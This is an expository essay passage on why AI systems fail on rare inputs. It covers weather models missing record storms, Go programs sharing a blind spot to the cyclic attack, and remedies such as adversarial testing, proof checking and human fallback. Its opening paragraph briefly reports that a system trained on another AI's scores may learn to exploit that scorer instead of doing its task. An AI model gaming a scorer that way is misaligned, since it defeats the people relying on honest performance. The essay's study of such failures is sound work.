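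The opponent can also be another AI system. Developers often train one AI system on scores from another, and this training favours whatever gets a high score, including answers that the scoring system overrates. Gleave and colleagues warn that the system being trained may learn to exploit the scoring system instead of doing its task.

The mix of cases a system faces can also change without an opponent causing it. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record* that heat records over land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate. A weather model's performance on past cases may therefore not be enough to predict how well it will handle future ones.

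### Storms stronger than any in the training data

An AI weather model predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, an early model that takes relatively little compute to train. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the records.

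The full training data covered the years 1979 to 2015. The researchers measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, with lower pressure meaning a stronger storm. For one version of the data, they removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the samples, including roughly all tropical storms of Category 3 or above. For comparison, they made another version of the same size by removing randomly chosen samples that had no strong storms. Two more versions each lacked the strong storms from just one ocean region.

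Researchers trained five networks on each of five data sets, 25 in all. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. For each storm, each network made forecasts from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

| Training data | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | fairly accurate, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed | about the same |
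| All strong tropical storms removed | pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from one ocean region | storms in that region intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the networks trained without strong storms first predicted that the hurricane would weaken, and the pressures they predicted stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a devastating one, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in the training data, these networks typically predicted that it would weaken towards the range they had trained on.

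Standard accuracy scores did not reveal the failure. The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker storms and even the paths of the strongest storms. These scores average over the whole globe, and Category 5 storms are rare.

The 988 hPa cut-off applied only to the tropics, so these networks had trained on many storms with equally low pressure outside the tropics. Training on those storms did not help, probably because they form by different physical processes. Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help, although location is implicit in the model's input.

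FourCastNet is an old model by now. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three leading newer AI models with a physics-based model from the European weather centre ECMWF on local records for heat, cold and wind. The test data for 2020 alone contained about 249,000 such records. Most of the AI models were more accurate on temperature overall, but the physics-based model was more accurate on records at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record.

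Two replies from October 2026 dispute what this shows. The AI models in that study produce a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose temperatures of 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 degrees are equally likely and the record is 41. The best forecast of the average is 40. Only 42 breaks the record, so if researchers look only at record-breaking days, that forecast appears two degrees too low. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. When they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, the physics-based model still performed better. But they were still comparing a forecast of the average with a single simulated course of the weather, which does not smooth out extremes in the same way.

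Both replies therefore test ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that 39 to 45% of heat records in 2022 were above every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the share was 9 to 17%. A routine statistical correction brought the physics-based ensemble down to 9 to 16%, so this measure alone exaggerates the difference, but the AI models also scored better on most other measures after the correction. Van Velthoven and colleagues likewise found that AI ensembles did better on heat and cold records, even those broken by wide margins, but that the advantage for wind shrank as the records became more extreme.

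These replies weaken the claim that AI models generally fail on record weather, but they do not refute the 2025 experiment. A local record may be ordinary elsewhere in the world. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 in the training data for that area. Two AI models predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The researchers then trained one of them further on data in which they had capped the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai at 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30, although it still predicted the surrounding weather pattern correctly. The model had evidently relied on heavier storms elsewhere rather than extrapolating beyond its training data.

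Newer models have also improved at forecasting cyclones, though unevenly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the best AI ensemble located about 90% of 41 storms from 2025 more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble, but still predicted peak winds that were too weak. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) largely overcame this weakness by also training a model on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Three days ahead, its wind speed predictions were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised physics-based model. They present this as evidence against the view that machine learning is poor at extremes. The result also fits the 2025 experiment, because the remedy was to add data on strong storms. No one has tested whether any of these models could forecast a storm stronger than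 every similar one in its training data.

The failure on storms differs from an algorithmic blind spot. A few lines of code can trace a ring of stones exactly, but no short program can predict how strong a hurricane will be in five days. Even a perfect model of the physics would leave some uncertainty, because small errors in the starting conditions grow. The strong storms were also outside the range of the training data on a simple measure, air pressure, whereas a ring consists of ordinary stones in ordinary local arrangements and is unusual only in its overall shape.

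### When several systems share a blind spot

Trusting several systems when they agree gives no protection on positions that all of them misjudge. If three programs are each wrong on 1% of positions and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on one position in a million. But if one position in 1,000 contains a ring that all three misjudge, they are all wrong at least 1,000 times as often.

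Tseng and colleagues list the Go programs KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable to the cyclic attack, although different teams built them. A player who checked KataGo's verdict on a ring with Leela Zero could easily have got the same wrong answer. Even the transformer program built to avoid convolution misjudged rings, including on boards as small as 11 by 11. All these programs had probably trained on very few large rings.

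Training several copies of the same network doesn't solve the problem either. The forecasts for Hurricane Lee came from five networks with different random starting weights, each run from 51 starting conditions. When the training data contained no strong storms, all 255 forecasts showed Lee weakening at first. A forecaster who trusted them because they agreed would have been badly misled.

Systems that work in different ways can provide better evidence. Alet and colleagues found that their AI model's errors were no more correlated with those of physics-based models than those models' errors were with one another, and often less. Adding the AI model to the US National Hurricane Center's standard average of several models reduced errors in predicted storm paths by 28% on average. Much of that gain could come from the AI model's own accuracy. The wind speed results are better evidence that combining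 different systems helps, because at longer forecast lengths the AI model did worse than the standard average, yet adding it still improved that average.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI weather models, by contrast, tend to fail on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. Their evidence is that the models tend to predict record-breaking weather in the same places and at the same times. Accurate forecasts would also agree, so this is weaker evidence than a correlation between errors. But researchers calculate error correlations mostly from ordinary cases, and two systems whose everyday errors are unrelated may still fail together on a rare kind of input.

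### What each remedy guarantees

| Remedy | What it guarantees | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | the failures it finds are real | other failures may remain |
| Exact code for the exact part of a task | correct results for that part on every valid input | the network still handles the rest |
| Machine-checked proof of an output | the output meets a formal statement | many tasks have no such statement |
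| Warning signal for unfamiliar inputs | at best, a known detection rate on kinds already tested | a familiar-looking input can still be a new kind |
| Human fallback | no fixed level of performance, but a judge with different weaknesses | the person must step in before it is too late |

Adversarial testing is much better than random testing at finding rare failures because it searches for them. But a failed attack does not prove that the system is safe, since the attacker may need more training.

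A similar search is possible without an opponent. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They found changes that gave it a path like Hurricane Sandy's, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms are useful for emergency planning but less reliable as a test of the forecasting model, because the model generates them. If the model couldn't produce very strong storms, this kind of search would not reveal that.

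Exact code removes a failure completely where a complete rule exists. For example, one rule stopped KataGo from passing too early, but it did nothing against the ring attack. A program can count a ring's liberties without error, but whether the ring survives depends on future moves, and no short rule determines the outcome.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. If a network outputs that two points in a graph are connected, it can also output a path between them, and a few lines of code can confirm that every link exists. If it outputs that they are not connected, it can also output a set of points containing one but not the other, and the code can check that no link leads out of the set. As long as the code has the right graph, these checks reject every wrong answer, whatever blind spots the network has.

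Proof-checking software does the same for mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, with a formal proof that a computer has verified. They contrast this with elementary mistakes such as miscounting coffee mugs in a picture, where no formal check is available. A proof covers only the statement as written, so someone still has to check that it matches what they meant. In Go, a proof that a ring is safe would have to cover every possible reply by the opponent, and there are usually far too many.

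Sun and colleagues (2025) call for signals that warn when a weather model is failing. The simplest is to check whether an input lies outside the range of the training data. This would have worked for forecasts that began when a storm was below 988 hPa, but it would have been less useful a day before the storm reached that level, when the pressure was still in the normal range. A check of individual stones or small areas would find nothing unusual about a ring on a Go board. The system's own confidence is not a substitute, since KataGo's confidence is high for most of a typical game that it loses to the attack.

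False alarms are a further problem when failures are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of dangerous inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If one input in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 inputs produce 95 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones. About one warning in 54 is real, so people may start to ignore the warnings.

Falling back on human judgment helps because people and networks tend to make different mistakes. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center use Alet and colleagues' model alongside others and issue the official forecast themselves. But a person who overrules a better system will usually make the result worse. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model had predicted storm paths more accurately than the Center's official forecasts so far that year. Forecasters therefore need a specific reason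 to depart from the model, such as an observation that contradicts its forecast.

In Go, someone who replaced every KataGo move that looked wrong would throw away many excellent ones. A person who knows about the cyclic attack can watch for rings and take over only when one appears, but this works only for blind spots that people have found. Waiting for KataGo's estimate of its winning chances to fall would often mean taking over too late to save the ring.
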